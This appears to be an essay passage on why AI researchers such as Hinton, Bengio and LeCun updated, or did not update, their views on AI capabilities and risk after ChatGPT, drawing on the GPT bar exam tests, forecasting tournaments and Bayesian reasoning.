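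Trying a model firsthand might persuade people more than a benchmark score does. A reader can suspect that a high score comes from leaked questions or flattering examples, and someone who makes up her own questions can rule out much of that. But experience can mislead people too. In a 2004 study of decision-making, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who sampled a gamble's outcomes gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds did. A user who has had twenty good answers from a chatbot may likewise give too little weight to the one in fifty that is badly wrong.

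Comparing people who had early access to GPT-3 with those who did not is also far from a fair test, because those who joined the waiting list were probably more open to being impressed. Dugan, who used GPT-3 himself but was not won over to scaling, is a clear exception to the pattern.

Bommarito and Katz's bar exam paper is unusually useful evidence because they recorded their surprise within weeks of the tests. The two law professors had spent thousands of hours on related problems over two decades. In December 2022 they bought a practice exam and ran it 107 times on text-davinci-003, varying the prompt and settings. The best combination scored 50.3%, and they wrote that they "did not expect" such proficiency with so little effort. Partly because of rumours about GPT-4, they predicted that a model might pass within 18 months. GPT-4 passed in less than three months.

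They began just after ChatGPT's release, so the publicity may well have given them the idea, but it did not produce the result. If they had run the test on the earlier text-davinci-001, they would have found a score only nine points above guessing and might have dismissed it. Many people who tried a language model for the first time that winter may also have looked because of the publicity and found real evidence when they did.

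Delayed attention fits the change in Hinton's and Bengio's beliefs about risk better than the change in their beliefs about capabilities. Hinton's argument about digital copies used facts he had known for years. Bengio understood Stuart Russell's argument in 2019 but still believed the danger would matter only in the distant future. In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio says he had been interested in the harms of AI for about a decade, and that he was writing the arguments down partly because he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. ChatGPT gave both men a reason to think it would soon matter whether a superintelligent machine would seek power, though it gave them no evidence about whether one would.

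Colleagues' influence is easiest to see in citations. Bengio cites Hinton's May 2023 Cambridge lecture for his claim that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, and repeats the comparison with human speech at 39 bits a second. But he had signed the pause letter in March, so the lecture cannot have started his change of mind, though private conversations might have. Hofstadter had seen an interview with Hinton before giving his own dates. All three men mentioned 5 and 20 years. Three people guessing independently about something so uncertain would be unlikely to choose the same two numbers, so these are better treated as closer to one forecast than three.

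Respected colleagues do not usually have this much effect. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and skilled forecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity, with rewards for persuading others. Their beliefs hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI. The tournament ended weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it shows how little argument alone changed people's minds at the time. Hinton's arguments probably had more effect on people whom the chatbots had already unsettled.

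LeCun had shared a prize and written a lecture with both men, saw the same models and lived through the same publicity, but he did not change his mind. He had never regarded fluent language as a sign of reasoning, so he thought a fluent chatbot was about as likely to appear whether or not scaling was enough. By Bayes' rule, someone who holds that view and starts out 10% confident that scaling is enough would still be about 10% confident after seeing ChatGPT, however many people were talking about it.
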